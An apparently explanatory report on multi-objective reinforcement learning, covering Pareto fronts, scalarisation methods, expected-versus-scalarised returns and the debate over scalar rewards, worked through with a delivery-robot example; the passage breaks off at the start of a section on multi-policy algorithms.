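# Multi-objective reinforcement learning, Pareto trade-offs and explanations by reward type

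## Vector rewards, value vectors and the Pareto front

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the consequences of its actions which behaviour earns the most reward. In the standard form, the reward at each moment is a single number. Multi-objective reinforcement learning replaces that number with several, one for each thing the program should gain or avoid, and looks for worthwhile compromises between them. Reward decomposition also keeps the rewards separate, but does so to show people which kinds of reward led the program to a choice.

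### The standard problem

The program that makes the choices is the *agent*, and everything it cannot change at will is its *environment*. At each time step, the agent observes the *state* of the environment and picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a *reward*. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, illustrates this with a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The agent distinguishes only two states, high battery and low battery. It can search for cans or wait for somebody to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also go home to recharge. The reward is +1 for each can and −3 if the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue the robot.

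A problem of this form is a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, either directly or by assigning probabilities to the actions. For example, the can robot could have a policy of searching when its battery is high and recharging when it is low.

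The agent's aim is a large total of reward over time, not a large reward now. Most formulations shrink later rewards with a *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, so that the total (the *return*) is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a can that the robot picks up on the first step counts for 1, and a can ten steps later for about 0.35. Tasks that stop after a set number of steps often do without the discount and use the plain sum. Because chance enters into what happens, one compares policies by their expected return. The *value* V(s) of a policy in state s is the return one should expect from following it from s onwards. The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s now and following the policy afterwards. Q-values obey a recursion that most learning algorithms exploit, the Bellman equation:

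Q(s, a) = E[r + γQ(s′, a′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy picks in s′, and E is the average over random outcomes. The equation holds because the return is a sum, which can be split into the first reward and the rest.

With one reward, "best policy" has a clear meaning. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates the classical result that at least one deterministic policy has the highest value in every state at once.

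Under Sutton and Barto's *reward hypothesis*, we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of one scalar signal. The can robot fits this hypothesis, but its designer had to choose how to weigh a flat battery against lost cans. A reward of −3 for a flat battery makes a rescue exactly as bad as losing three cans, and nothing in the office fixes that rate.

### From a number to a vector

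A *multi-objective Markov decision process* leaves that decision open. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the full definition, which has six parts: the states S, the actions A, the transition probabilities T, the discount factor γ, a distribution μ over starting states, and a reward function **R**. Only **R** differs from the standard problem. It returns a vector of d numbers, one for each *objective*, with d at least 2. In the can robot's case, a can could earn (1, 0) and a rescue (0, −1). The 3 no longer appears in the rewards because nobody has yet had to say how many cans a rescue is worth.

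Everything built on the reward becomes a vector too. The *value vector* of a policy π is

**V**(π) = E[**r**₁ + γ**r**₂ + γ²**r**₃ + …]

where the starting state comes from μ. One computes it objective by objective, exactly as before, and writes the results side by side. Q-values get the same treatment: de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, define an action-value function that returns, for each state and action, one expected discounted total per objective.

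A delivery robot might have two objectives. Its first reward is 1 for each parcel it delivers, and its second, given at the end of its shift, is the number of units of charge left in its battery. Shifts have a fixed length, so no discount is needed, and a policy's value vector consists of the average number of parcels delivered and the average charge left per shift. The robot can choose from four policies.

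| Policy | Parcels delivered | Battery left |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 9 |
| D | 5 | 3 |

A delivers seven more parcels than C but finishes with eight fewer units of charge. A is better on parcels and C is better on charge, and the vectors don't specify how to weigh one against the other. Value vectors are called *partly ordered* because only some pairs have a better member. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) gives a simple example with three returns, (0, 10), (5, 5) and (10, 0), none of which can be called best without further information.

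Even with a single reward, policies are only partially ordered, as *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) points out, because one policy may have the higher value in one state and the lower value in another. Within any one state, though, the two values are single numbers and can always be compared. With several objectives, it can be impossible to rank two policies even in the same state, and the classical guarantee of a best policy no longer holds.

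### Dominance and the front

Some comparisons survive. B delivers more parcels than D and also leaves more charge, so nobody who wants parcels and charge has a reason to run D when B is available. *Pareto dominance* makes this exact. Policy π′ dominates policy π when

Vᵢ(π′) ≥ Vᵢ(π) for every objective i, and Vⱼ(π′) > Vⱼ(π) for at least one objective j.

π′ dominates another policy when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The second condition means that two policies with the same value vector don't dominate each other. For B and D, the comparisons are 6 ≥ 5 and 4 ≥ 3, and both inequalities are strict.

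The *Pareto front* is what remains after one strikes out every policy that some other policy dominates. If Π is the set of available policies, the front is

{π ∈ Π : no π′ in Π dominates π}.

Of the six pairs among the four delivery policies, only B and D show dominance, with B dominating D. In each of the other five pairs, one policy is better on parcels and the other on charge. A, B and C therefore form the Pareto front. D is excluded because B dominates it, even though A and C do not. Any move along the front improves one objective and worsens the other, and each step from A to B to C gives up parcels for charge.

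Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, reserve "Pareto set" for the policies and "Pareto front" for their value vectors. Hayes and colleagues use "Pareto front" for the policies, and also for the value vectors when the context is clear. In this report, "Pareto front" can refer to either.

We can discard D without asking what the robot's owner wants, as long as the owner's *utility function* is increasing. A utility function turns a value vector into one number that measures how good it is for a particular person, and it is increasing if more of one objective with no less of the others always raises that number. B scores higher than D under every such function. Conversely, Hayes and colleagues identify the front with the policies that are best under at least one increasing utility function. An owner with a van full of urgent parcels would take A, and one whose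 robot cannot recharge before the next shift would take C. A depot that needs at least five parcels a shift, and beyond that wants to keep as much charge as it can, would take B. Preferences only determine which point on the front to choose, which is why Reymond and colleagues can say that the front, once learned, stays fixed when the decision maker's preferences change.

The front does depend on which policies are available and which objectives are included. If B is removed from the table, D joins A and C on the front. Suppose D sends the robot along quieter streets than B does, and the neighbours mind the noise. If noise becomes a third objective, B no longer dominates D, and D becomes a candidate. Hayes and colleagues give a realistic example in which an agent controls city traffic and total pollution is one of its objectives. A map of the results shows high pollution around a school,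 and the remedy is to split the objective in two, one for the city overall and one for sensitive places. Dominance is therefore a safe reason to reject a policy only to the extent that the objectives cover what people care about.

There is also disagreement about whether the front is the right thing to compute. Earlier work mostly took it as the solution by definition. Hayes and colleagues, like Roijers and colleagues before them, object that it is typically too large and may cost too much to find, and that people often know something about the utility function in advance which would cut the search down. When randomised policies are allowed the front often has infinitely many members, so in practice, as de las Heras Molins and colleagues note, algorithms aim at an approximation. The objection seems right as far as it goes. It concerns how much of the front one needs, though, and not whether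 a dominated policy could be worth keeping: for anyone with an increasing utility function it never is, so long as the policy that dominates it remains available. (Smaller sets that suffice for particular kinds of preference, the coverage sets, depend on how one combines the objectives.)

### Two reasons for keeping rewards apart

Roijers and colleagues argue that even if someone has to settle the balance between objectives in the end, it doesn't always make sense to settle it at the start and train on a single number. Converting a multi-objective problem into an ordinary one takes two steps, first choosing the function that combines the objectives and then building a single-reward problem whose expected return matches it. They argue that either step can be impossible, infeasible or undesirable. They grant that one number is the natural choice for some tasks, such as money gained or lost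 for an agent that trades shares.

The first step can be difficult for several reasons. Sometimes the right balance is unknown at training time. Roijers and colleagues imagine a public transport system that should cut both travel time and pollution, where pollution has a market price that changes daily and the system is too complex to replan every morning. Computing a set of policies in advance that contains a best one for any price avoids this replanning. Preferences may also emerge only after training. *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (Thakar, Dixit and Tumer, 2026) gives the example of a walking robot trained for speed, whose engineers realize they want more stability only after watching it walk.

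Sometimes people disagree about how to balance the objectives. If a faster train line would spoil a beautiful view, a single designer may be unable to put a figure on the loss, and members of a committee or legislature would put different figures on it.

People find it much harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose between actual alternatives, such as finished policies.

The preferred balance between objectives may also change over time. Hayes and colleagues give the example of military purchasing, where plans run for ten or fifteen years and successive governments have different priorities. If a set of policies has already been learned, a new government can switch to another one without waiting for an agent to retrain.

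Even when one person has stable preferences, tuning a single reward can hide better options. Hayes and colleagues compare two studies of a wet clutch, a mechanical coupling that should engage both fast and smoothly. The first study trained on one reward that captured both aims and got acceptable results. The second tried several utility functions with various settings, and some of the resulting policies were better than the first study's. A single reward might also have produced those policies, since every utility function outputs one number. But the comparison suggests that a team that stops at the first acceptable policy may miss better ones.

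In all these cases several policies matter, because nobody can yet say which one is right. Reward decomposition starts from the opposite situation. The balance is already in place, as a plain sum, and there is one policy to understand. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, take the example of a racing game in which the agent swerves. Did it swerve to get closer to the goal or to avoid a crash penalty? The total Q-value of swerving cannot settle the matter, since it lumps the two together. They therefore split the reward into *reward types*, meaningful parts that add up to the total, while the agent goes on maximising the total as before. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, did the same for a small strategy game with six types, among them damage to enemy forts and damage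 to friendly ones, and drew the agent's expectations for each type as a bar. (How an agent learns a separate Q-value for each type is a further matter.)

As long as parcels and units of charge have no common measure, A, B and C all remain options for the delivery robot. If the owner declares that one unit of charge is worth one parcel, the totals are 11 for A, 10 for B, 12 for C and 8 for D, so C is the best option. An employee who sees the robot deliver three parcels in a whole shift may still want to know why, and "12 is more than 11" is a poor answer. A better answer is that, compared with A, the robot gave up seven parcels and saved eight units of charge. The employee might reply that charge is not worth that much. The explanation would then have reopened the question of how to balance parcels against charge, which the sum had settled.

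Hayes and colleagues make a similar point about a household robot that breaks a vase. An agent with a single score could report only that swerving would have lowered its value by 3.451. With separate objectives, it could report that swerving would have almost eliminated the risk to the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by 0.5 per cent. A critic can then tell whether the agent overestimated the risk to the dog, a prediction error, or predicted correctly but somebody had given a harmless bump too much weight.

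### Who chooses the compromise

Managing a reservoir is a standard multi-objective problem. Gates at the outlet of a lake control how much water flows downstream and how high the lake stands. Farmers need water in the irrigation season, so the operator should store it through winter and spring. But a fuller lake is more likely to flood, and people on the shore want the level kept within a range that avoids floods and allows recreation. Hydropower and navigation add further objectives. Hayes and colleagues leave the choice to a local council or government, after the parties have seen the possible policies. They object to the usual practice, in which an engineer combines penalties for floods and dry fields into one reward, because the engineer has to guess other people's preferences.

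No single council or government could choose the trade-off for the Nile. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2025) models four dams, with monthly decisions over twenty years about how much water each one releases. Its four objectives, which belong to three countries, are to reduce irrigation deficits in Egypt and in Sudan, keep the water at Egypt's High Aswan Dam high enough to generate power, and increase the hydropower that Ethiopia gets from its Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam. Egypt fears that the Ethiopian dam will reduce the flow that reaches it, and negotiations have stalled. A Pareto front would show the three governments what each of them would give up under each compromise, at least within the model, but they would still have to negotiate which point to accept.

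Wind farm operators must balance power against fatigue, because turbines that produce more power also suffer more fatigue, which shortens the life of their parts. Each turbine also leaves a wake of slower air that affects its neighbours. Turning an upstream turbine slightly away from the wind can steer its wake clear of the others and raise the farm's total output, but it also increases loads. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control* (2026), most farms still use a greedy strategy in which every turbine faces the wind and maximises its own power. Hayes and colleagues report that where controllers do weigh power against loads, operators often set the weights from experience. The researchers would prefer to give operators a range of strategies, from those that reduce wear to those that favour output.

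Åstrand, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Load constrained wind farm flow control through multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning*, let people set the compromise as a limit instead. In a simulated farm of three turbines, they rewarded extra power and penalised only increases in blade fatigue loads beyond a cap of 10, 20 or 30 per cent above the greedy controller's loads. In a test with turbulence that was not used in training, all the agents produced more power on average than the greedy controller, and looser caps mostly went with more power. However, the agents with the 10 per cent cap produced more than those with the 20 per cent cap, and did not always stay within their limit. The test used one set of agents per cap and one stretch of simulated wind, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. Still, an operator who had chosen the strictest cap in this test would not have got the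 compromise they asked for.

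## Combining objectives into one number

A wind farm operator can settle a trade-off between objectives by capping fatigue loads, putting a price on wear, or ranking the objectives by importance. Each method ranks policies by their value vectors, usually through a utility function u, called a *scalarisation*. The choice of function affects which points on the Pareto front an agent can reach and whether the standard learning algorithms still work.

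### Weighted sums

The simplest scalarisation multiplies each objective by a weight and adds up the results:

u(**V**) = Σᵢ wᵢVᵢ

The weights are positive and sum to 1. Hayes and colleagues consider this the typical choice when the objectives are goods that people trade on an open market, since the weights are then prices. A weighted sum also has a practical advantage. A return is itself a sum, so one can apply the weights to each reward as it arrives and end up with the same total:

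**w**·(**r**₁ + γ**r**₂ + …) = **w**·**r**₁ + γ(**w**·**r**₂) + …

Combining the objectives into one number leaves an ordinary single-reward problem, which any standard algorithm can tackle. Many popular single-reward benchmarks have rewards that are really weighted sums of several objectives, according to *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, the reward is 1.5v + 0.001c + h, where v is forward speed, c is a term that penalizes control effort and h is a bonus for not falling over.

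For the delivery robot, let w be the weight on parcels and 1 − w the weight on charge. The four policies then score as follows.

| Policy | Parcels, battery | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 1) | 1 + 9w |
| B | (6, 4) | 4 + 2w |
| C | (3, 9) | 9 − 6w |
| D | (5, 3) | 3 + 2w |

A has the highest score when w is above 8/15, and C does when w is below it. B never has the highest score, because it scores higher than A only when w is below 3/7 and higher than C only when w is above 5/8, and no value of w satisfies both conditions.

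An owner who tunes w will therefore see only two kinds of behaviour. Moving w from 0.53 to 0.54 adds seven parcels a shift and uses eight more units of charge, while moving it from 0.54 to 0.99 changes nothing. Hayes and colleagues warn engineers that outcomes need not change in proportion to the weights, so doubling the weight on power may not double a plant's power output.

B never has the highest weighted sum because of the shape of the front. On a plot with parcels on the horizontal axis and charge on the vertical axis, a straight line from A to C passes through about 5.6 units of charge at six parcels. B has only 4 units, so the front has a dent there. Choosing the policy with the highest weighted sum is like sliding a straight ruler in from the upper right until it touches a point. The weights set the ruler's angle, but the ruler can't touch a point inside a dent at any angle. Researchers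 call such a part of the front *concave*.

The policies that some ruler can touch make up the *convex hull*:

CH(Π) = {π ∈ Π : for some **w**, **w**·**V**(π) ≥ **w**·**V**(π′) for every π′ in Π}

In geometry, "convex hull" means the whole filled-in shape, but here it means only the policies along the shape's upper-right edge. The robot's convex hull consists of A and C. A *convex coverage set* is any subset of the convex hull that contains a best policy for every choice of weights. It can be smaller than the hull when policies tie. Suppose the robot also had a policy E worth (6.5, 5), which lies on the line between A and C. All three policies score 5.8 at w = 8/15, so E belongs to the convex hull, but a coverage set can leave it out because A or C scores at least as high at every weight. Algorithms that search over weights are designed to find a convex coverage set.

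### Scalarisations that can pick B

An owner who likes B needs a different rule. One option is to measure how far each policy falls short of an ideal point **z**, which combines the best value of each objective. For the robot, **z** is (10, 9), with A's parcels and C's charge. *Chebyshev scalarisation* looks only at the largest weighted shortfall and prefers the policy where it is smallest:

u(**V**) = −maxᵢ wᵢ(zᵢ − Vᵢ)

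With equal weights of ½, A's largest weighted shortfall is 4, C's is 3.5 and B's is 2.5, so B wins. Varying the weight on parcels can select every point on the front: C below 5/12, B between 5/12 and 2/3, and A above 2/3. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Murillo-González, Ali and Liu, 2026) restates the general result that this rule can select any Pareto-optimal solution with the right setting, whatever the shape of the front.

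Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, define four more rules, all of which rank policies by their expected returns.

The *minimum* rule, u(**V**) = minᵢ Vᵢ, scores a policy by its lowest objective value. A *threshold* rule sets a target cᵢ for each objective and counts how many targets a policy meets. A *constraint* rule maximises one objective among the policies that keep another at or above a limit c, and ranks policies that miss the limit by how close they come to it. A *priority order*, or lexicographic order, compares two policies on the most important objective first and uses the next one only to break a tie. These rules give the following results for the robot.

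| Rule | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of parcels and charge | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | B |
| Targets met (5 parcels, 3 units of charge) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | B or D |
| Most charge with at least 5 parcels | 1 | 4 | misses limit | 3 | B |
| Parcels first, then charge | 10, 1 | 6, 4 | 3, 9 | 5, 3 | A |

The threshold rule ranks B and D equally, although B dominates D, because anything beyond a target doesn't count. Chebyshev scalarisation can produce similar ties. With equal weights, a policy worth (5.5, 4) would score the same as B, since both fall five units short on charge. Neither rule is strictly increasing, so anyone using one should check whether another policy dominates the winner.

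The minimum and Chebyshev rules also contain an implicit exchange rate between objectives. If the owner measures the ten-unit battery's charge in per cent, the policies become (10, 10), (6, 40) and (3, 90), and the minimum rule now picks A, although the robot and its environment have not changed. Anyone who uses these rules to compare quantities of different kinds first has to decide how to put them on one scale.

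A strict priority order needs no exchange rate, because no amount of a lower objective makes up for any loss in a higher one. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, study such an order with safety as the first priority. In their illustration, an agent gives up a high reward on one side of a map because the other side is safer. At another spot, where both directions are equally risky, it goes for the reward. A weighted sum with a very large weight on the first objective comes close to a strict priority order but never matches it. For example, with weights of 0.99 on parcels and 0.01 on charge, a policy that gave up a hundredth of a parcel for one more unit of charge would score slightly higher.

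Under a strict priority order, the second objective would hardly ever matter, because two policies rarely tie exactly on average parcels. *Thresholded* priority orders count the higher-priority objective only up to a target. With a target of five parcels, A, B and D tie on the first objective and B wins on charge.

Non-linear rules can also be harder to train with. Neural networks learn by following gradients, which are the directions in which small changes improve the score. Under Chebyshev scalarisation the gradient comes only from the objective that is currently furthest behind, and it jumps whenever another objective takes over that place. Murillo-González and colleagues use a smooth version in its stead:

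u(**V**) = −μ log Σᵢ exp(wᵢ(zᵢ − Vᵢ)/μ)

As μ approaches 0, this becomes the Chebyshev rule. The drawback of smoothing is that the rule behaves more like a weighted sum as μ grows. For the delivery robot with equal weights, B wins at μ = 1, but C wins at μ = 5, as it does under the weighted sum. Murillo-González and colleagues adjust μ during training, lowering it to sharpen the rule and raising it again when the gradients of different objectives conflict.

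### Deep Sea Treasure

The standard test for concave fronts is a small game called Deep Sea Treasure. Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021) describe the original version in *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem*. A submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid ten cells wide and eleven deep, and moves one cell at a time. Each step lowers the time objective by 1, and the game ends when the submarine reaches one of ten treasures. They find the game rather basic, since the submarine can reach only 60 cells and the result of every move is certain.

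*Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists the treasure values in the original version as 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 16, 24, 50, 74 and 124. The smallest treasure is one step away and the largest is 19 steps away. A straight line between these two extremes would pass through about 110 at 17 steps, where the treasure is worth 74. The other seven treasures are also below the line. Every treasure is on the Pareto front, but only the two extremes are in the convex hull.

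Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, ran this version with eleven weightings, trained for 400,000 steps on each, and averaged the results over ten trials. Learners that used weighted sums ended with two of the ten points, the extremes. Those that used Chebyshev scalarisation ended with three. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of undominated vectors for each action and doesn't scalarise, found nine.

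The missing tenth point is the treasure worth 24, which takes 13 steps to reach. With Shah and Jeewa's discount factor of γ = 0.9, it is worth 6.78, with a time penalty of 7.46. The treasure worth 16 takes only nine steps, so after discounting it is worth 6.89, with a penalty of 6.13, and dominates the treasure worth 24. The front therefore has nine points at this discount factor, and Pareto Q-learning found them all. The two scalarised learners did miss points on the front. Weighted sums could not have avoided this, because part of the front is still concave after discounting and no choice of weights reaches the points there.

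Weighted sums can find more solutions than Chebyshev scalarisation, as they did in Shah and Jeewa's experiments on Four-Room, a game with three objectives in which the agent collects coloured shapes. Nobody knows the game's true Pareto front, so it is unclear how much either method missed.

Some papers use other treasure values. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient* also lists a convex version, with values from 0.7 to 23.7, in which weighted sums can in principle find every point. *Deep Sea Treasure* in MO-Gymnasium, a widely used software library, loads a convex map unless the user asks for the concave one. A good score on "Deep Sea Treasure" therefore may not show whether a method can find points in dents in the Pareto front.

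### Random mixtures

Choosing between policies at random is another way to get past a dent. Suppose the delivery robot tosses a coin at the start of every shift and follows A on heads and C on tails. On average it delivers 6.5 parcels and finishes with 5 units of charge, which is better than B on both counts. Any mix that uses A for 43 to 62 per cent of shifts dominates B.

If such mixtures are available, B is no longer on the Pareto front, which becomes the straight line from A to C. More generally, Hayes and colleagues report that when policies may be random, a convex coverage set is enough to build a best policy for every increasing utility function, linear or not. Hidden convexity, a result that *SURF* (2026) relies on, explains why. Choosing a policy is equivalent to choosing an *occupancy measure*, a record of how often the agent takes each action in each state. An average of two occupancy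 measures is also an occupancy measure, and expected returns average in the same way, so the front cannot have a dent.

This weakens the usual complaint about weighted sums. They can't find B, but an owner who cares only about averages and doesn't mind the coin doesn't need B. Weighted sums still can't choose the mixture. At w = 8/15, A, C and every mix of the two score 5.8, and at any other weight one of the pure policies scores strictly highest, so somebody has to find A and C first and then decide how often to use each.

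The owner can settle that decision by setting a constraint. Suppose the robot must finish with at least 5 units of charge on average and should otherwise deliver as many parcels as possible. Of the four original policies, only C meets this limit, and it delivers 3 parcels. The even mix of A and C also meets it and delivers 6.5 on average. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) states that a constrained goal may have only random optimal policies, whereas a single reward always has a deterministic one. Shakerinava and colleagues show that optimal policies under a priority order keep many of the convenient properties they have with a single reward, but that under constraints they do not.

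Randomness is not always acceptable. Hayes and colleagues note that patients would probably object if a policy picked their medicine at random, and that nobody should consider a dam policy with some chance of emptying the reservoir onto a town, however good its other outcomes are. The robot could avoid randomness by running A and C on alternate shifts, which gives the same long-run average. This policy is deterministic but *non-stationary*, because it depends on something besides the current state (here, the previous shift). However, alternating doesn't help an owner who needs every shift to be balanced.

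### Average outcomes and single outcomes

With random outcomes, one can apply a non-linear utility function at two different moments. *Scalarised expected returns* (SER) averages the outcomes first and then applies u. *Expected scalarised returns* (ESR) applies u to each outcome and then averages:

SER: u(E[**r**₁ + γ**r**₂ + …])

ESR: E[u(**r**₁ + γ**r**₂ + …)]

SER and ESR give the same value when the utility is a weighted sum, because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages. For other functions they can differ widely. Suppose the utility is min(parcels, battery) and each policy's outcome is certain, so that every shift under A gives exactly (10, 1). A robot that follows A on 40 per cent of shifts and C on 60 per cent averages 5.8 parcels and 5.8 units of charge. Its utility under SER is 5.8, the highest of any mixture. Under ESR, the shifts with A are worth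 1 and those with C are worth 3, for an average of 2.2. B is worth 4 under both criteria, so the owner should choose the mixture under SER but B under ESR.

So B is the best policy for somebody who needs both parcels and charge on every shift, even though no weighted sum selects it and a coin toss dominates it on average. This is the strongest reason to care about concave parts of the front.

If B's outcomes also varied from shift to shift, its ESR value could be lower than 4. A value vector contains only averages, which are enough to calculate the SER value but generally not the ESR value.

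The right criterion depends on how people experience the results. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, a commuter with a flexible employer can arrive late on some days if early days make up for it, so SER is appropriate. If each late arrival brings a fine, the commuter needs ESR. ESR also suits a patient who undergoes a treatment once. Cassimon and colleagues give two technical examples. A traffic light controller runs repeatedly, so its average performance matters, but a search for a good neural network design may run only once, so the design it returns matters.

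### Why a non-linear utility breaks the Bellman equation

An agent using the Bellman equation can ignore the rewards it has already collected. They add the same amount to every option, so it can choose the action with the best future return. This reasoning fails when the utility function u is not linear.

Suppose the robot is halfway through a shift and can finish it in two ways. It can deliver four more parcels and end with 2 units of charge, for future rewards of (4, 2), or return at once and end with 4 units, for future rewards of (0, 4). The utility is again min(parcels, battery), so if we count only future rewards, delivering has a utility of 2 and returning has a utility of 0.

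If the robot has delivered nothing so far, delivering is indeed right. But if it has already delivered four parcels, the totals are (8, 2) and (4, 4), with utilities of 2 and 4, and it should return. The position and the battery level may be identical in both cases, so a policy that looks only at those can't be right in both. Hayes and colleagues write the failure as an inequality, in which **R**⁻ is the reward so far and **R**⁺ is the reward still to come:

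max E[u(**R**⁻ + **R**⁺)] ≠ u(**R**⁻) + max E[u(**R**⁺)]

Applying u to each reward as it arrives works for weighted sums but fails here. Each delivery gives a reward of (1, 0), and the final step gives 0 parcels and some charge. The minimum is 0 every time, so every policy would earn a total of 0 and the robot would have nothing to learn from.

Under ESR, the remedy is to let the policy depend on the rewards so far as well as on the state. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) uses a learner of this kind with Chebyshev scalarisation to look for the concave points of Deep Sea Treasure. The method that Shah and Jeewa tested doesn't track past rewards. It measures the distance to the ideal point from Q-values, which cover only future rewards. This may partly explain why it found only three treasures, when a Chebyshev rule over whole policies could have found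 all of them. An agent that tracks past rewards has more to learn, however, because it must learn what to do for each combination of state and past reward.

SER is harder to optimise when the environment is random. After an unlucky outcome, the best action may depend on how well other runs turn out, which the agent can't observe during its own run. Ding (2022), in *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making*, studied this in a small problem called Space Traders, using learners that keep vector Q-values and apply a non-linear utility when choosing actions. Adding statistics from earlier runs helped, but the learner still did not always find the best deterministic policy. Committing to a whole plan in advance was more dependable in principle, but does not scale to larger problems.

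### The dispute over scalar reward

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving to maximise a single number, the reward. In their view, this scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, as well as risk-seeking or risk-averse attitudes. They regard multi-objective methods as solutions to special cases. Such solutions usually do not generalise, they argue, whereas a solution to the general problem would also cover the special cases.

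Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a scalar reward is the special case of a vector with one entry, so a method that handles vectors also handles scalars, but not the reverse. They grant that a scalar reward can express a weighted sum of objectives, but point out that no weighting ranks a policy in a concave part of the front highest and that a priority order cannot be reduced to a single number. They also argue from biology that, although evolution may select for reproduction alone, the animals it produces have separate drives such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain. These drives operate on different time scales, since pain requires an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours. Even if a scalar reward could produce general intelligence, they would advise against using one because they expect a higher risk of unsafe or unethical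 behaviour.

The biological argument seems the weakest of these. Animals' several drives show that such a design was useful in evolution, but a single signal might still produce the same behaviour. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* is critical of scalar reward, but concedes that a fixed function can combine several drives into one number and that weights which change with context can be made part of the state. It attributes the difficulty to the form of certain goals, such as gathering food while keeping risk within a budget.

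Skalse and Abate prove that if a single *Markov* reward, one that depends only on the current state and action, can rank all policies in the same order as a multi-objective rule, then some weighted sum of the original rewards can too. A single Markov reward therefore cannot reproduce rules that use the minimum across objectives, thresholds, constraints or priority orders, except in trivial cases such as a limit that every policy meets. Skalse and Abate compare the theorem to a result of the economist John Harsanyi, who showed that under certain conditions a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

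Skalse and Abate also contradict the claim about risk, showing that no Markov reward can reproduce risk-averse preferences over total return. For example, a cautious person may prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble's average return is 5.5.

How much this weakens the position of Silver and colleagues depends on what it means for a reward to express a goal. Skalse and Abate note that for any one deterministic, stationary policy, some scalar reward makes it optimal. A designer could get the robot to follow B by rewarding every action B would take, but would have to know B already, and the reward would no longer have anything to do with parcels or charge. Skalse and Abate prefer to require the whole ranking because agents in complex environments seldom find the optimum, so a reward should also rank good second-best policies above bad ones. This requirement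 is sensible in practice, but it is stronger than the one in the usual wording of the reward hypothesis.

Their theorem also assumes a fixed set of states. If the robot's state includes the number of parcels it has delivered, the robot can receive a reward of min(parcels, battery) once, at the end of the shift. This is a single Markov reward, and maximising it is exactly the ESR problem. Adding the return so far to the state lets a scalar reward express risk aversion in a similar way. This method can't, however, capture SER with a non-linear utility. When the utility is the minimum of the two averages, the 40/60 mixture is better than any other mixture of A and C, but any scalar reward that makes it optimal also makes A and C optimal.

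Other results use different definitions of a task. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) considers three: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of the paths an agent can take. For each definition, there are environments and tasks that no scalar Markov reward can express. The paper also gives efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward whenever one exists. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) shows that for every set of acceptable deterministic policies, barring degenerate cases, some multidimensional reward separates those policies from the rest.

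Priority orders can be defended differently, by dropping one of the four axioms about preferences between gambles that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used to argue for a single utility. That axiom, *continuity*, requires that if p is at least as good as q and q at least as good as r, then some gamble between p and r is exactly as good as q. Shakerinava and colleagues build on Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem that, without continuity, the remaining axioms lead to a vector of utilities in order of priority. Continuity fails if someone regards an outcome as so bad that no ordinary gain justifies any chance of it, however small. Whether anyone should hold such a preference is debatable, since almost every useful action carries some small risk. But holding it is not inconsistent, and no scalar reward represents it.

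Vamplew and colleagues also give an argument from changing preferences that doesn't depend on these theorems. If the value of a unit of charge falls from one parcel to half a parcel, a robot that has kept the vectors (3, 9) and (10, 1) can calculate the new totals, 7.5 and 10.5, and switch from C to A at once. If it had learned only the old totals, it would have to learn again.

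## Learning policies for many trade-offs

When the price of charge falls, the delivery robot can switch from policy C to policy A only if somebody has already trained both. The robot has four policies to compare, but most agents have far too many to list. A problem with eight states and seven actions has 7⁸ (about 5.8 million) deterministic policies. *Multi-policy* algorithms look for the useful ones without trying them all. They differ in what the user supplies at the end (weights, a desired return, or a choice from a finished list) and in which parts of the Pareto front they can miss.

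### Solving at chosen weights

The simplest approach is to fix the weights, train an ordinary single-reward agent, and repeat with other weights. Spacing the weights evenly wastes most of the training runs, because they return duplicates. For example, eleven weights on parcels, evenly spaced from 0 to 1, would return C six times and A five times.

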